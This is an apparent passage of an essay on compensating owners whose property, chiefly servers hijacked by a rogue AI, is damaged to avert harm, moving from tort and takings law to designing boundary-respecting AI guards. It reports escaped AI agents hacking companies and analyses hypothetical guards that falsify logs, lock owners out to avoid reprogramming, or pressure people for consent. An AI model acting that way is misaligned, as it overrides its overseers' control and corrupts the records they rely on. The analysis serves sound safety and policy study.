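In *Rights and Compensation* (1980), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson agrees with Feinberg that the hiker infringed the cabin owner's right, and she takes the hiker's debt as evidence of this. People often cause each other losses without owing anything. If a rival supplier takes half of the dental firm's customers, the firm loses far more than the cabin's owner did, but the rival owes it nothing because the firm never had a right to those customers. The obvious explanation for the hiker's debt is that the owner still had a right to the cabin during the blizzard.

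In *Rights and Duties of Compensation* (1984), Phillip Montague denies that this follows. Even if the hiker must pay, the duty could have some other source. A variation on the dental firm's case supports him. Suppose the director answers the phone, hears about the patients and wipes the server himself. Nobody has infringed his rights, yet it would be shabby of the hospital to leave him with the whole bill. A right can also be infringed without compensation being owed. A mother who runs across her neighbour's lawn to protect her child infringes his property right, but she owes him no money if the grass recovers.

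A defender of Thomson could reply that the hospital would owe the director only gratitude, whereas the cabin's owner can insist on payment. This reply is plausible for small sacrifices, but less so if the director gave up a month's income to save a hospital that could easily repay him.

The dispute affects who should pay. If the firm is owed money because its right was infringed, the engineer owes it first, because she acted against the firm. If the firm is owed money because it is unfair to leave one party with the cost of saving others, the hospital owes it, and the engineer seems to have the weakest duty to pay, since she gained nothing. Both explanations may be partly right, in which case the firm could claim from the engineer, and she could claim from the hospital.

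### Whether payment buys permission

Nozick asks in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* whether people may cross one another's boundaries as long as they compensate the victims afterwards. If so, the engineer doesn't need to plead necessity. She could wipe any server she liked if she fully compensated its owner, which for Nozick means leaving the owner no worse off than before.

He gives several reasons against a general rule that people may harm others if they compensate them, and one is fear. Someone who expects a stranger to break his arm next month will be afraid until then, even if he knows the stranger will pay for it. People whose arms are never broken will be afraid too, and nobody will compensate them because nothing has happened to them. Similarly, if anyone could wipe a server as long as they paid for the damage, many firms would spend money guarding against it, including firms that no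 one ever touched.

Another reason is that full compensation leaves the entire gain with the party that crosses the boundary, and Nozick sees no reason why that party should get all of it. Suppose the wipe costs the firm $6,000 and the hospital would pay up to $50,000 for it. If they bargained beforehand, they might settle halfway, at $28,000. With full compensation, the hospital pays only $6,000 and keeps the $44,000 gain. There are also losses that no payment can make good, such as a death.

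Nozick is more willing to allow a boundary crossing with compensation when bargaining beforehand is impossible or too expensive. This exception applies here because the director didn't answer his phone. A bargained price would also be a poor standard for compensation in an emergency. If the director woke up and demanded $50,000 while patients were dying, he would be basing his price on their danger rather than on his records.

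Necessity can justify damaging someone else's property even when the person who does the damage can't pay for it. A penniless hiker may still break the cabin window, and an engineer with no savings may still disable a hijacked machine to save the patients. Being able to pay doesn't justify unnecessary damage, so an engineer with a rich employer may not wipe a server to save herself an hour's work.

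### The dock and the burning house

The leading American case on private necessity is Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co., which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in 1910. The steamship Reynolds had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they gave way. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 in damage to it.

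The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by keeping it at the dock, which damaged the dock. The shipowner would not have had to pay if the storm had driven the ship into the dock without anyone choosing to keep it there. Two judges dissented because they thought that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of storms.

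The engineer's wipe is just as deliberate, but she is protecting a hospital's patients, whereas the shipowner was saving his own ship. Under section 263 of the Restatement of Torts, she is still liable for the harm even though a third party gets the benefit. She would have to ask the hospital to reimburse her, and it is less certain that a court would make it do so.

Her lawyer could argue that the dock, unlike the server, wasn't endangering anyone. Under American law, a farmer can generally kill a dog that is attacking his sheep and owe its owner nothing. The firm's lawyer would reply that the invoices weren't part of the attack on the hospital, and that the firm didn't choose to have a hijacked server the way an owner chooses to keep a dog.

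The rule is different when property is destroyed out of public necessity. On Christmas Eve 1849, a fire was spreading through San Francisco, and the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop it. The owners were still carrying out their goods, and they later sued for what they could have saved. In Surocco v. Geary (1853), the Supreme Court of California held that they were owed nothing. The judges reasoned that the community's needs overrode the owners' rights, and that the state didn't have to pay because destroying the house wasn't taking it for public use.

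The court also noted that the fire would have destroyed the house anyway. This point doesn't apply to the dental firm, whose records the AI had left intact. The goods in the house are a closer comparison, since the owners might have saved more of them, but the court refused compensation for the goods too.

Under these two cases, the engineer probably has to pay the firm if she protects one hospital, but probably doesn't if she protects a whole region's emergency services, even though the firm's loss is the same. A common defence of Surocco is that an official who had to pay personally might hesitate while the city burned. That is a good reason to spare Geary, but it doesn't explain why the city shouldn't pay. The California court hoped that the legislature would provide for compensation.

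### Dangerous things and bystanders' things

Under German law, who pays depends on whether the damaged thing was the source of the danger, as a neighbour's falling tree would be, but not a chainsaw borrowed from the neighbour to cut it down. Section 228 of the German Civil Code allows a person to damage another's thing to avert a danger that comes from the thing itself, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. The person owes the owner nothing unless the danger was their own fault.

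Section 904 of the German Civil Code covers things that have nothing to do with the danger. Their owner has to tolerate the damage only if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened harm is disproportionately large compared with the damage. The owner can then claim compensation. The Code doesn't specify who owes it, but German courts have generally held that the person who acted does. That person can usually seek reimbursement from whoever she helped.

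The dental firm's server is attacking the hospital, so section 228 seems to apply and the firm bears its own loss. If the engineer borrows the architect's clean server to fight the AI and the AI destroys his drawings, section 904 seems to apply and she has to pay him. It is less clear which section covers the florist, whose website threatens nobody but runs on the same physical computer as the dental firm's server and the AI. Lost data are a further difficulty, because the Code defines a thing as a physical object and the disk belongs to the host. A court would have to read either section somewhat broadly to cover a tenant's records.

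The exception for fault would apply to a developer that carelessly let its model escape and then, with the host's help, wiped the dental firm's server to stop it. Section 228 would make the developer pay for the damage, whereas a stranger who wiped the server for the same reason would owe nothing.

The German distinction makes sense for the rescuer, who shouldn't have to work out what she might owe before stopping something dangerous. It is harsher on the owner. Someone who keeps a large dog accepts some risk in return for its company, but the dental firm gained nothing from the AI. The firm may still deserve compensation even if the engineer doesn't have to pay it, which is a reason to look for another payer.

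### When the police cause the damage

Police have carried out most known operations to clean hijacked machines, so the American cases on buildings that police wrecked are probably the best guide to what a machine's owner could recover. The building owners relied mainly on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

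In 2015 an armed man suspected of shoplifting hid in a house that Leo Lech owned in Greenwood Village, Colorado. Police fought him for 19 hours with explosives, gas and an armoured vehicle, and left the house uninhabitable. Rebuilding it and replacing its contents cost nearly $400,000, and the city offered $5,000. In Lech v. Jackson (2019), a federal appeals court held that the officers had been enforcing the criminal law and had not taken the house for public use, so the city owed nothing under the Takings Clause.

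In July 2020 an armed fugitive held a 15-year-old girl hostage in Vicki Baker's home in McKinney, Texas. Police used armoured vehicles, explosives and toxic-gas grenades, and a jury later put Baker's losses at $59,656.59. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (Higginson, 2023), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that the Fifth Amendment required no payment because both sides agreed the officers had done only what was necessary. The Texas Lawbook reports that the judges expressed sympathy for Baker, who was not at fault.

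Under this reasoning, the more clearly necessary the wipe was, the weaker the dental firm's federal claim becomes. Baker's praise for the police helped the city. An owner whose server the police have wiped would do better to argue that the police could have paused it instead.

Baker then sought the same money under the Texas Constitution, which requires compensation for property "taken, damaged, or destroyed" for public use, and won. The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2026) relies on *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), in which police destroyed a family's house while recapturing three escaped convicts. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Steele* that "innocent third parties are entitled by the Constitution to compensation for their property", without calling the police action wrongful.

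Texas allows a defence of great public necessity. The Fifth Circuit quotes Steele's examples of war, riot, pestilence and other great public calamities, and its warning that mere convenience isn't enough. A rogue AI's attack on one hospital probably wouldn't qualify, but an attack that shut down power across the state might. Owners could then go unpaid in the kind of emergency where police would wipe the most machines.

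Georgia law has also moved in owners' favor. In 2021, police searching for drugs flew three helicopters and an airplane so low over a farm that they destroyed two rows of legal hemp. Capitol Beat puts the damage at about $37,000. The state argued that it never has to compensate owners for damage caused by police work. According to *SWAT takings*, a collection of posts on a property law blog, the Georgia Supreme Court rejected that argument on September 9, 2026. The ruling let the farm's claim go forward but did not decide whether the state must pay.

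Federal law hasn't settled who pays when police damage an innocent person's property. *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split* (Buehler, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear two more cases on October 19, 2026. In one, police in South Bend, Indiana, fired tear gas into Amy Hadley's home while looking for a suspect who had never been there. In the other, police wrecked Carlos Pena's print shop in California while trying to catch a man who had broken in. Times Leader's *State police powers don’t eclipse the Bill of Rights* puts Hadley's loss at $16,000 and Pena's at $60,000. One appeals court had held that the Takings Clause doesn't cover legitimate police work at all, and the other that the police owed nothing because their actions were necessary.

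The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Hadley's case leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it, and Hadley's lawyers plan to continue in state court. The headline of WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that the police are not liable. In a separate case about cars Chicago impounded over parking tickets, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, urged lower courts to define any exemption for police narrowly and to explain where it comes from, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit*.

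Hadley's case is the closest to a false alarm, such as wiping a machine that no AI had touched. If the Indiana courts also turn her down, she will have paid for a mistake she did nothing to cause.

State constitutions don't help much against the FBI because they bind states and cities, not the federal government. Federal courts haven't been generous to owners either. In AmeriSource v. United States (2008), the government seized more than $150,000 worth of a wholesaler's medicines as evidence against a pharmacy and kept them until they expired. The wholesaler was innocent, but the appeals court held that the government owed it nothing. A firm whose server the FBI wiped could expect the government to make the same argument.

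Cost may be a smaller obstacle to paying owners than governments suggest. The Institute for Justice's *Public Benefit Private Burden* finds that governments often refuse to pay for damage caused by police even when they could easily afford it. The institute represented both Baker and Hadley, so it is not neutral in this debate.

### An $8,000 wipe

In an invented example, wiping the dental firm's server costs it $8,000 in lost orders and staff time. Without the wipe, the firm would still have had to pay a technician $2,000 the following week to remove the AI and change the passwords. The wipe therefore adds $6,000 to the firm's losses.

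The table shows who bears the $8,000, assuming that the wipe was necessary and that courts treat the records as property.

| Rule | Who wipes | The firm bears | Someone else bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private necessity, as in Vincent | The engineer | $2,000 | $6,000, the engineer |
| Public necessity, as in Surocco | The engineer or an official | $8,000 | Nothing |
| Section 228, for a dangerous thing | The engineer | $8,000 | Nothing, unless she caused the danger by her own fault |
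| Section 904, if it applied | The engineer | $2,000 | $6,000, the engineer, who may claim it from the hospital |
| Fifth Amendment, as in Baker (2023) | City police | $8,000 | Nothing |
| Texas Constitution, as in Baker (2026) | City police | $2,000 | $6,000, the city |

The firm bears the $2,000 in every row because the engineer and the police didn't cause the break-in. Whether the firm can recover it from the developer is a separate matter.

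How much of the loss the wipe caused depends on what would have happened without it. If the AI was about to scramble all the records beyond recovery, the wipe may have added nothing, just as the San Francisco house would have burned anyway. If the server was clean and the engineer had the wrong machine, the firm wouldn't have needed the technician, so the wipe caused the entire $8,000. If the wipe also erased the logs, it may be hard to prove which case applies. It seems fair to resolve that doubt against the person who could have copied the logs first and didn't.

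### Whether the developer is liable

A developer whose carelessness let the AI escape is responsible for the break-in as well as the emergency that followed, so it should arguably pay all $8,000. No court has settled whether it must. Stan wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (August 2026) that nobody was quite sure who is liable when an agent hacks a company without a human telling it to.

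Criminal law is unlikely to help the firm, because prosecutors would struggle to prove intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, former Justice Department official Kiran Raj says nothing suggests the companies told their agents to enter other networks. Even a conviction might bring the firm little money, though courts can order offenders to pay restitution.

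The firm can also sue under the Act, but it faces the same difficulty with intent. The Act rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, and a developer would surely argue that a badly trained model is negligently designed software. The firm could answer that its claim concerns how the developer ran a test, not how the developer designed the model.

An ordinary negligence claim looks more promising. The firm would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its loss. In the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the developer to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. Under the traditional rule, though, a tiger's keeper must usually pay for the harm it does even if he locked the cage properly. If courts applied that rule to the testing of dangerous AI agents,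 the firm wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But courts apply such strict liability to few activities, and it is hard to predict whether this will be one of them.

The developer could also object that the engineer, not the AI, wiped the server. Section 445 of the Restatement answers this objection fairly well. If someone's negligence puts others in danger, normal efforts to avert the danger don't relieve that person of responsibility for the harm those efforts cause. The developer would therefore still be responsible for the damage from a reasonable wipe, but might not be if the engineer acted recklessly, for instance by wiping 40 servers because one of them looked suspicious.

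The kind of loss matters too. Courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for lost income alone when the defendant hasn't injured the claimant or damaged its property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, the California Supreme Court rejected claims from local businesses that had lost customers but suffered no physical damage. The dental firm may get past this rule if erased records count as damaged property, but the dentists who couldn't order gloves probably won't.

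The firm also has to find out whose AI it was. OpenAI took a week to connect the July attack to its own agents, even though it had their logs. If an intruder had modified a freely available model, the original developer might not have been careless, and the intruder might be anonymous or have no money.

Congress could make claims for damage easier or much harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

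### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, because it knew how dangerous the models were and still tested them in an insecure set-up without proper supervision. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

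According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) adds that the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the higher figure comes from OpenAI itself and that nobody has separately confirmed those cases as cyberattacks. The figure therefore doesn't show that the agents carried out 80 attacks on outsiders.

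The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safe its testing was. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. It argues that people who use internet-connected computers shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' experiments.

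That principle would favour the dental firm, but the firm wouldn't necessarily receive any money from the suit. The state wants an injunction, civil penalties, an order to abate the nuisance, the surrender of profits and the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition. Civil penalties go to public funds, and returning OpenAI's gains wouldn't replace the records that an innocent owner lost, because OpenAI didn't gain those records.

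The penalties might also be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both named defendants liable, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate one.

The order to abate the nuisance may be more useful to owners. In an earlier California nuisance case, over lead paint, a court ordered three companies to finance a fund for making homes safe, and they settled in 2019 for $305 million. A similar fund could pay for removing leftover programs from hijacked machines. But the courts in the paint case distinguished removing a hazard from compensating people for past losses, so the fund might cover the technician's $2,000 if the AI was still on the machine, but probably not the lost orders.

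OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The first reply isn't much of a defence, since a danger is easier to foresee when everyone in the industry knows about it, but the reports and safeguards may affect what a court orders.

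No court has ruled on the allegations. If a court later finds that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, owners who sue for their own losses may be able to use the finding and the evidence behind it.

### Who should pay in the end

The developer is the strongest candidate to pay in the end if its carelessness let the AI escape. It profits from the work that created the risk, and it can do more than anyone else to reduce it. If each wiped server costs the developer $8,000, it has more reason to spend money on a better sealed test environment. The server's owner can do little to prevent the damage beyond installing updates.

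The engineer should pay only if she was careless, for instance because she wiped the server without calling the host. The rule in Vincent would make her pay even if she did everything right. That is reasonable for a shipowner who saved his own ship, but it is a bad rule for a stranger who helps a hospital, because the sensible response is not to help. Complete immunity would go too far, since someone who never pays for mistakes has less reason to run a second test. If a court follows Vincent, the hospital should reimburse her.

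Maritime law has an old method for dividing this kind of loss among those who benefit. When a captain throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save the ship, the merchant and everyone whose property survives share the loss in proportion to the value each had at stake. Suppose the wipe saves the hospital $94,000 worth of property and costs the firm $6,000. The loss is 6 percent of the $100,000 at stake, so the hospital pays $5,640 and the firm bears $360. The method is fair to everyone who benefits, but it works only when someone can identify them all. An AI that relays attacks through a server might have attacked 500 other targets by Monday, and none of them would know that the wipe had saved them.

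When the police act for the public, the public should pay. The $6,000 is part of the price of the operation, like the officers' overtime, and spread across a city it costs each taxpayer almost nothing. A police force that has to budget for the damage may also look harder for a way to pause the machine instead. Officers don't pay personally, which weakens the usual objection that they might hold back in an emergency to save money. If a city would let patients die to avoid a $6,000 bill, its liability rules are not the main problem. After paying the owner, the public can sue the developer to get its money back.

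Insurance can pay faster than a lawsuit. A policy that covers lost data might pay the firm within weeks, minus a deductible of perhaps $1,000, and the insurer could then pursue the developer with better lawyers than the firm could afford. But many small firms have no such policy, and those that do may find that its terms exclude the damage. Baker's home insurer refused to pay for the damage the police had done. Making owners insure themselves would also leave them paying, through their premiums, for a danger other people created.

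A fund is the best way to pay for the damage when nobody can identify the developer or when it has gone bankrupt. The United States already has a fund for oil spills, financed by a tax on oil. It can pay for damage when the company responsible doesn't, then try to recover the money. Developers of powerful models could finance a similar fund. This would be slightly unfair to careful developers, who would pay for the careless ones, and the makers of small models might escape the levy even though their models are the easiest to run on stolen hardware. These seem smaller faults than leaving the whole loss with whichever owner's machine the AI happened to hijack.

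A fund would also suit losses too small to sue over. If an operation disables 10,000 household routers and each replacement costs $60, the total is $600,000, but no household will hire a lawyer to recover $60. The internet provider could credit each customer's next bill and claim the total from the fund.

Somebody should pay the owner quickly, whoever bears the cost in the end, because a firm with eight employees and a missed payroll might not survive for six months. Baker waited almost six years, from July 2020 to May 2026, for the appeals court to uphold her award.

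## What an AI that must respect boundaries could do

A security company could give the engineer's job to an AI system, the guard, that watches thousands of machines and acts within seconds. The engineer can think about one server and explain her decision afterwards, but the guard's designers have to decide in advance when it may cross an owner's boundary, which others may not cross without the owner's consent. They could forbid it from ever doing so.

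### Davidad's sufficiency hypothesis

In December 2022, davidad proposed the "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* ("deontic" means having to do with duties). It holds that people can list harms such that a very powerful AI that avoids them all will very probably not wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad, even if nobody has told it what makes a life good.

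Davidad imagines a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts possible courses of events. Each course gets a score for each harm on the list, which is zero if the harm doesn't occur and negative if it does. The hypothesis is that humanity is very probably safe if all the scores are close to zero, and that it is feasible to keep them there with technology that science can reach. He compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music.

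Davidad hoped that boundaries would supply much of the list. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin says more cautiously that leaving boundaries intact covers a good part of safety but not all of it. A commenter quoted alongside *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of duties would be enough. Davidad added a note in March 2024 that a later research programme, Safeguarded AI, had made most of his draft outdated, so the draft is better evidence of the idea than of his current plans.

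### The night watchman

*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects davidad's remarks on what such an AI might do. In August 2022 he described a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that would give its citizens basic security and do nothing else. The phrase comes from political theory, where a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In February 2023 he wrote that the watchman must be able to threaten force credibly, but perhaps should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors".

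If the watchman has to respect even an aggressor's boundary, it certainly has to respect the dental firm's. It could block the attack at the hospital's network without entering the firm's server. It is less clear whether it could enter the server to delete the attacking AI, because davidad's remark doesn't settle whether that might count as defending the firm's boundary or as a second intrusion.

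Davidad also warned that the watchman's failure could be disastrous, because everyone would depend on it. A watchman that only one company uses can do less damage, but if it runs on every large network, a mistake in its rules will affect all of them at once.

### A limit on one's own acts or a goal for everyone

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick distinguishes two ways to take rights seriously. You can treat them as constraints on your own acts, which you may not violate whatever other people do, or as a goal, which means keeping violations to a minimum, whoever commits them. Suppose a mob will burn down a neighbourhood unless the authorities punish someone for a crime. Punishing a man they know to be innocent would mean fewer violations overall, so they should do it if rights are a goal, but they may not if rights are constraints.

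In Nozick's view, a person isn't a tool for other people's purposes, even when using that person would save three others from the same treatment. On this view, someone can care about break-ins and still refuse to commit one to prevent five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this kind of refusal looks paradoxical only if acts are wrong because of their bad results, which Nozick denies. He left open whether a constraint may be broken when nothing else would prevent a "catastrophic moral horror".

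Davidad's plan seems to use a constraint at first and a goal later. According to a footnote, the AI's score would reflect only the effects of its own actions while it was building planetary-scale infrastructure. After that, the list would presumably cover harms no matter who caused them. An AI that had to leave a hijacked machine alone during the first period might then have to enter it once that period ended.

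### Four rules and 1,000 machines

Suppose a rogue AI runs on 1,000 hijacked machines. The guard can stop it on 900 of them by asking the hosts to suspend the accounts, which their contracts allow. Nobody can reach the owners or hosts of the other 100 in time, and tonight the AI will use each of those machines to break into five more. The guard could enter the 100 machines and delete the AI without damaging any files. Assume for now that this always works.

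| Rule for the guard | Machines it enters | New break-ins | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross a boundary | 0 | 500 | Whether the next victims can protect themselves |
| Minimise crossings by anyone | 100 | 0 | Whether the forecast is right |
| Cross only if necessary | 0 to 100 | 0 to 500 | The evidence about each machine |
| Cross only with authorisation | 0 to 100 | 0 to 500 | How soon someone with authority says yes |

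A guard that may never cross a boundary can still warn the likely victims and offer them a filter for their own networks. If 300 of the 500 install the filter in time, only 200 break-ins remain. The rule leads to much more harm if the attacking AI keeps spreading. If each newly hijacked machine leads to five more the following night, there will be 500 break-ins the first night, 2,500 the second and 12,500 the third. In total, 15,500 owners would have suffered a hostile break-in so that 100 others could avoid a harmless entry by the guard.

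A guard that minimises total crossings enters the 100 machines because 100 is less than 500. It doesn't need to be confident that this will work. With a one-in-four chance of success on each machine, it would prevent 125 break-ins on average. The remaining 375 plus its own 100 entries make 475 crossings, still fewer than 500, although 75 of its entries would achieve nothing. Entering reduces the total only if the chance of success is above one in five. If only 9 percent of the machines it suspects are really hijacked, as can happen in a mass scan, each entry prevents fewer than half a break-in on average, so the guard should stay out.

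The same arithmetic allows much worse things than cleaning hijacked machines. Suppose the guard could prevent the 500 break-ins only by taking over 400 clean computers for their processing power. By that reasoning it should take them over, because 400 is fewer than 500. The owners of those computers would be in the same position as the innocent man whom the authorities punish to calm the mob.

Counting crossings also gives a glance at a log file the same weight as the loss of a business. *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* separates crossing a boundary, such as stealing from a house, from destroying it, such as burning the house down, and treats preventing destruction as more important. If the guard had to wipe the 100 machines, and a wipe counted as much as ten break-ins, wiping them would score 1,000, against 500 for leaving them alone. But someone has to choose that weight, and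 if it were four, wiping would score only 400 and the guard would go ahead.

Davidad's watchman would judge an outcome by its worst-off citizen instead of adding up crossings. The formula quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* scores that citizen by violations of their boundary and any shortfall in basic resources. Suppose an owner loses 10 points from a break-in and another 20 from a wipe. Wiping 100 hijacked machines to prevent 500 break-ins would take away 2,000 points in total and prevent the loss of 5,000. But 100 owners would each lose 30 points, whereas without the wipes nobody would lose more than 10, so the watchman wouldn't wipe the machines.

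This protects each owner from bearing the burden of everyone else's safety, which Nozick would probably welcome. But if one firm elsewhere has already permanently lost 40 points, the worst score is fixed at 40 whatever the watchman does tonight. The formula then gives the watchman no reason to prevent the 500 break-ins, even if a single email would do it. The designers could fix this by comparing the next-worst-off citizens whenever the worst-off are equal. The essay rejects the broader idea of having an AI minimise violations.

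Under necessity, the guard must show that entering each machine meets the conditions. If it has good enough evidence for 70 of the 100 machines, it enters those and accepts 150 break-ins from the other 30, five from each. The harm prevented must also be far greater than the harm done, so the guard's method matters. Suppose each break-in means a $2,000 repair, so the five from one machine cost $10,000. A clean deletion that costs the owner $300 for a check-up would pass. A wipe that costs the owner $6,000 probably wouldn't, because $10,000 isn't far more than $6,000.

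The guard enters a machine only if the owner, the host or a court has authorised it. If the 500 break-ins are spread evenly over ten hours and a judge approves the entries after four, 200 break-ins have already happened and the guard can prevent the other 300. All 500 happen if the judge refuses or has no power to approve. A judge may lack that power under the US botnet rule when no human is guilty of the intrusion.

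### How people and AIs could misuse each rule

An attacker who learns that the guard never crosses a boundary will choose machines whose owners are hard to reach, such as an office server over a long weekend. The rule that protects innocent owners from the guard may therefore make their machines more attractive to intruders.

A guard that minimises the total number of boundary crossings, including other people's, can be blackmailed. Someone could demand access to a bank's server and threaten to break into ten other machines if the guard refuses. If the guard believes the threat, it opens the bank's server because one crossing is better than ten. The threat would be pointless against a guard that never crosses boundaries. An attacker could also plant false evidence to make the minimising guard enter a competitor's network.

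A guard that judges necessity for itself collects the evidence, decides whether it is sufficient and then acts. The engineer is in a similar position, but she makes one such decision a night and a court can question her about it. A guard might make 10,000. If it wrongly decides that breaking in is necessary in 1 percent of them, it breaks into 100 machines a night without justification. A guard with hidden aims would be worse, because it could describe any intrusion as an emergency and falsify the logs to support that claim.

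The guard's designers could reduce this danger by keeping the logs where the guard can't change them and letting it pause machines but not wipe them. They could also have a separate system check the evidence before the guard acts. That check must not rely only on the guard's reports, or it will repeat the guard's mistakes.

A guard that needs permission can act too late, and a rogue AI that controls the director's email can send it a false answer. If owners reward the guard for obtaining consent, it may also become very good at pressuring people to give it, even in the middle of the night.

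Owners can give permission before an emergency. In a comment on *Deontology and Tool AI* (Nathan1123, 2022), Vladimir Nesov suggests that duties are less a way of making decisions than of carrying out decisions already made. People who set the rules can then predict that the AI will follow them, and plan for it. A hosting contract could say that a guard may pause a machine for up to 12 hours if it attacks others and nobody answers the phone. If 80 of the 100 owners had signed such a contract, the guard could act on their machines at once, leaving 100 break-ins instead of 500. Those 80 owners would also have had a chance to read the terms without being rushed.

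### D'Alessandro's doubts

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI can follow respectable moral rules and still be dangerous. He focuses on deontology, the family of moral theories that judge acts by duties and permissions rather than mainly by results. If morality and safety conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, he would choose safety, partly because human extinction is irreversible and partly because we may be wrong about morality or about whether the AI has understood it.

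Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone. D'Alessandro shows how an AI could get from there to a disturbing conclusion:

1. Having a child causes a person to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit.
3. An act that harms is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater.
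4. The benefits of an ordinary life aren't dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

He also discusses an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that if causing harm is much worse than allowing it, it is best to do almost nothing. Even a trip to the shops can slightly change when other people conceive a child, and so which child is born. Whoever takes the trip helps to cause all the harms in that child's life, while someone who stays at home only allows whatever harms occur instead.

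D'Alessandro argues that an AI with such views might attack someone instead of merely refusing to help, because its duties about its own acts may extend to its future acts. The guard might expect its owners to reprogram it next month and use it to enter 500 machines. If it aims to keep its lifetime total of crossings low, it has a reason to lock them out of its control system today, because that one crossing would prevent 500. It has no such reason if its rule is only that its next act must not cross a boundary. The designers therefore have to write the ban as a limit on each act, not as a target for the guard's total.

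The AI might also want other people to follow its rules, and try to persuade them to do so. D'Alessandro thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk humanity's leaders into voluntary extinction without breaking any rule against force. The guard's case is milder, but a rule against entering computers wouldn't stop it from frightening owners into giving up control of them.

### Whether an absolute ban solves the problem

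D'Alessandro argues that an obvious remedy, adding an absolute ban on harmful acts to whatever else the AI believes, works badly under uncertainty. Almost any act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI forbidden to take any such chance could do almost nothing. If the designers allow risks below some threshold, the threshold will be arbitrary.

Whether the guard may act on the 900 machines with cooperative hosts depends on whether it judges the requests separately or together. Suppose each request has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making the host cut off the wrong customer, and the guard may take no risk above 1 percent. Each request is well within that limit, but the chance of at least one mistake in 900 requests is 1 − 0.999^900, or about 59 percent. If the guard treats the whole operation as one act, it must leave all 900 machines running. The ban doesn't define what counts as one act,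 so the designers have to.

A simple ban also gives no guidance when every option breaks it. If the guard has already caused a fault that will cut off either a florist or a hospital, it should let the florist be cut off. D'Alessandro makes the same point with a forced choice between a thousand deaths and extinction. He also criticizes theories on which the number of victims doesn't matter. The watchman that ignores 500 break-ins because one citizen is already worse off is a similar case.

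*Absolutist AI* (2023) defends absolute bans on grounds of safety. We may be unable to tell what an advanced AI is trying to achieve, so it is valuable to know that it will never use certain means, whatever its goals. The paper also considers the difficulty with risk and offers a mathematical model for making such decisions. The safety argument seems strong for the guard, because its owners can check fairly easily whether it entered a machine, but not why.

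A boundary rule also avoids the problems in some of D'Alessandro's examples. It forbids interfering in someone's affairs without consent, but it doesn't forbid all harm, so it gives the guard no obvious reason to object to childbirth. D'Alessandro grants that libertarian deontology, which is based on self-ownership, may avoid at least some of the problems. In an online comment, D'Alessandro notes that boundary proposals have much in common with this tradition and advises their supporters to read its literature before reinventing its ideas.

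But D'Alessandro also points out that strong property rights make it hard to stop someone who is building a deadly virus in their own garage. A hijacked server poses the same problem, though its owner is innocent, because the danger is inside a boundary that the guard may not cross. Libertarians often agree that property rights must give way in some of these cases, but he doubts they have a principle that would prevent the catastrophes while leaving those rights otherwise strong.

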